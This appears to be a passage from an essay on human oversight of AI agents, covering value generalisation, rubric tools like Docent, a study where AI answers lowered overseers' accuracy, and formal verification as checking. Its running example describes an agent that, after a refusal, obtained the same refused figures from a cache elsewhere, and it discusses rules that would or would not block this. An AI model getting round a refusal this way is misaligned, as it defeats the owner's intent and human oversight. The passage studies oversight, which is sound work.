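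A commenter on a December 2024 post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues objected that people give different answers in different contexts and sometimes disagree with their own answers on reflection. This is a serious problem for quick judgments, since even professional ethicists gave different verdicts depending on the order of the cases. It is a reason to consult people more carefully, by giving them time, letting them discuss the case and describing it in several ways. Another objection is that future AI may be able to predict what people would say in new situations. But success with familiar questions doesn't show that an AI can predict answers to unprecedented ones, so somebody would have to put at least some of those to people to check the predictions.

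Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, proposes that AI systems should learn to extend human concepts and values on their own. The system would first notice that a situation is unlike those it knows, then choose the relevant concepts, and finally extend human values to the situation with less and less help. An earlier post in the series, *Value generalisation theory of change*, argues that several standard alignment problems are failures to extend a concept. One is Goodhart's problem, in which a measure stops tracking what people care about once it becomes a target. For example, "finish the report" may be a good measure of what the analyst wants while the agent can use only the company's files, but if it can use the whole web, it can finish the report in ways she would reject.

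If this worked, it could help most where people are too slow. An agent that shared the analyst's idea of what an owner means to withhold could stop at the cache without waiting for her. But the proposal is a research plan, and the ability it describes would probably make AI more capable in general, including at things nobody wants it to do.

Success is also hard to define. If an AI extends the concept of an intrusion, it can test its predictions about what agents will do next, but only people's considered verdicts can show whether the extended concept still covers what they meant to protect. Armstrong's system would therefore need to consult people at least while they were testing it, and again whenever their values changed. For now, detecting that a case is new seems the best part of the job to give to an AI. A false alarm causes a short delay, and the person still chooses the verdict. But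 if the AI misses a new case, nobody may be consulted, so people would have to check some of the cases it classifies as familiar.

### Rubrics, and assistants that steer

An overseer often starts with a worry that she can't state precisely. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce that helps make such worries precise. A user gives it a large collection of agent logs and a plain description of a behaviour, such as sycophancy. The tool produces a rubric, a detailed procedure for deciding whether a log shows that behaviour. Experts can then review the rubric, which is useful because, as Schwettmann points out, people disagree about what counts as sycophancy.

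A written rubric reveals disagreements that are easy to miss when people describe a case with a single word. For example, a rubric might replace "the agent got round a refusal" with three questions: did a system refuse a request, did the agent then get the same information elsewhere, and did the agent tell the user? The security engineer and the market researcher could both answer yes to all three and then see that they disagree about whether the owner's intention matters.

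But the tool has also suggested what to look at. None of the rubric's questions is about the owner, so an analyst who accepts the rubric may never ask about the owner. An assistant that supplies the concept may therefore influence the verdict, even though a person makes the decision.

Seeing an AI's answers can make people's judgments less accurate when the AI is wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of them about deceptive or unsafe AI behaviour. In one arrangement, people saw up to three answers from a Claude Sonnet model in random order, each with a short rationale. Overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% without assistance, 61.7% with it). But on the questions Sonnet got wrong when working alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

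Out of 1,000 typical questions, Sonnet would get 347 wrong. Unassisted people would answer about 127 of those correctly, and assisted people about 71. The assisted group would make up most of the loss by doing better on questions Sonnet got right, where an overseer adds nothing. People recognised 89.7% of detailed plans for unsafe actions when they had no help and 81.2% when they had the three answers.

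Offering alternatives didn't solve the problem. On two of the question sets, one about deception and one about values, the model's first choice was sometimes wrong while another answer on the list was right. In those cases, people choosing from the list picked the right answer only 11% and 16% of the time, although they didn't know which answer was the model's first choice. Perhaps the model's rationale for the wrong answer was more convincing.

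Shi and colleagues did not design the comparison to show cause and effect, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. A rubric might also steer people less than an answer does, because it is less direct. Researchers could measure this by giving two groups the same logs but different rubrics, only one of which mentions the owner's intention. If the verdicts differed, the researchers could ask both groups what else they would want to know. A group that never asked about the owner would have taken its concept from the tool.

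Until someone runs such a test, the analyst can judge a few logs and write down her reasons before she opens the tool. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied less on bad AI advice when they had to make an initial decision before seeing it. The analyst can also ask the tool for the logs that fit her rubric worst and read those herself.

### Checking instead of judging

Some questions don't require a person to judge the AI's work. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026, as Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that the proof was 17 million lines long. A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need more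 than six months to finish it.

Alpöge released the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A step that didn't follow would have made the check fail, however persuasive the argument looked. Lean's community certified the proof the next day after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes further computer checks that confirmed the result.

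People still had to make sure that the definitions and the final statement in Lean meant what mathematicians mean by them. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has a real part of one half, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathematicians use this function to study how prime numbers are distributed. If someone had mistakenly defined a function with no zeros, Lean would have accepted a short proof that all its zeros had a real part of one half, and the result would have had nothing to do with primes. The statement is far shorter than the proof, and mathematicians have studied the hypothesis since 1859.

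An overseer can use the same approach when she can state exactly what she requires. A program can check whether an agent opened a file outside an approved folder, whether a database has the same records after a move as before, or whether a payment exceeded a limit. For some software, engineers can go further and prove that a forbidden action can never occur, provided the hardware and the other programs behave as the proof assumes. How quickly she judges and whether the agent's method is new then matter much less, because the result is forbidden however the agent reaches it.

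"Did the agent intrude?" doesn't have that form, because the answer depends on what the owner meant. The company could replace part of the question with a rule that, after a refusal, an agent may not open an exact copy of the refused file anywhere else unless the owner agrees. A computer can recognise exact copies by comparing their digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. The people who write the rule can spend a week on it and apply what they learned from comparing and regrading cases. The rule would have stopped the sales agent if the cache held an exact copy of the file, but it wouldn't stop an agent that found the same figures typed into someone's presentation.
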